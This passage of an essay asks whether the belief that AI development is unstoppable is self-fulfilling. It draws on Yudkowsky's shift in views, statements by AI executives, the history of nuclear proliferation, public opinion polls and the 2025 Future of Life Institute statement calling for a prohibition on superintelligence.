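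So by 2022 he already held his later views of the danger and the alternatives, but he still wrote as though a halt could not be achieved. In the following year he seems to have changed his view of how people would react. He wrote in Time that, according to friends, people outside the industry who first heard that AI might cause human extinction said that perhaps nobody should build it. He wrote that this gave him a little hope because it was saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years, though he did not say that a shutdown was likely.

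He also kept much of his argument from 2001. He still thinks that voluntary or partial restraint will fail as computers and algorithms improve, which is why the limit he proposes on compute would have to keep falling. But he gave up the claim that humanity cannot act together. By 2025 he and Soares were arguing that governments hold back useful technologies all the time.

Yudkowsky's change of mind is only weak evidence that a halt is feasible, because someone who has ruled out every other way to survive will try the last one even if it is very unlikely to work. His change of mind is better evidence for the objection that belief in inevitability is self-fulfilling. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing him. But Yudkowsky did spend years telling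 clever and ambitious people that AI was enormously important, that bans were hopeless and that the best project should build it first, and some of them started companies.

### Telling the two apart

As long as everyone believes that AI is unstoppable, a prediction that would come true anyway looks the same as one that comes true because people believe it. The difference appears when people stop believing it. In the years after Grace's essay, many people in her field began campaigning to slow AI down. If hopelessness had been the main obstacle, their campaigning should have made a large difference.

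Some executives have endorsed pacing AI development, and members of Congress have written a bill to ban superintelligence, but no government has ordered a halt. President Trump's stated reason for refusing was that he wanted the United States to win, and the Chinese advisers in Hong Kong put development first. Nobody who thinks this way would change course on learning that a halt was feasible. Altman, by contrast, worried that competitors wouldn't coordinate, and Jared Kaplan said that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because others were racing ahead. Both reasons depend on beliefs about what others will do. So if all these people gave their real reasons, the objection that belief in inevitability is self-fulfilling seems to fit companies better than governments.

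A prediction can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Governments took the danger seriously enough to negotiate a treaty, and more than sixty years later nine countries have them. Unlike Altman, Kennedy presented the outcome he forecast as something to prevent.

Opinion polls can test one version of the premise, that AI is unstoppable because everybody wants it. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed about 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, and its 64% combines people who want to wait with people who want to stop forever. Respondents also give up nothing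 by telling a pollster that safety should come first. Grace thought that most people already found superintelligent machines alarming but did not consider them the world's most pressing problem, and politicians can safely ignore a worry that doesn't decide votes.

A British survey that Grace cites comes closer to measuring hopelessness. Respondents were more concerned than excited about six of the eight visions of AI that the researchers showed them. They felt they had no control over its development, and some explained this by saying that technology follows its own course. This combination of worry and powerlessness is what the self-fulfilling objection predicts. But respondents may be right to feel powerless, since an ordinary British citizen has very little control over what companies in California build.

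In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute also published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Because the statement sets conditions for resuming development, it is strictly a call for a long pause. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Obama and Biden. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

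That combination of names is more informative than the total. It shows that people who agree on almost nothing else can agree on this, and it lets other worried people see that they are not alone, which might begin to weaken a self-fulfilling belief in inevitability. But signatories choose themselves, so the total doesn't measure what share of people agree. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and even a signature from one of them may not mean much. Musk signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and founded xAI the same year.

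A better test would be to ask people whether they want a halt and whether they think others do. If most officials and executives in both the United States and China privately wanted one but assumed that hardly anyone else did, the belief in inevitability would be sustaining itself, and publishing the answers might be enough to weaken it. If most of them wanted to keep going, the prediction would be true for now, simply because the people with the power to stop AI did not want to.
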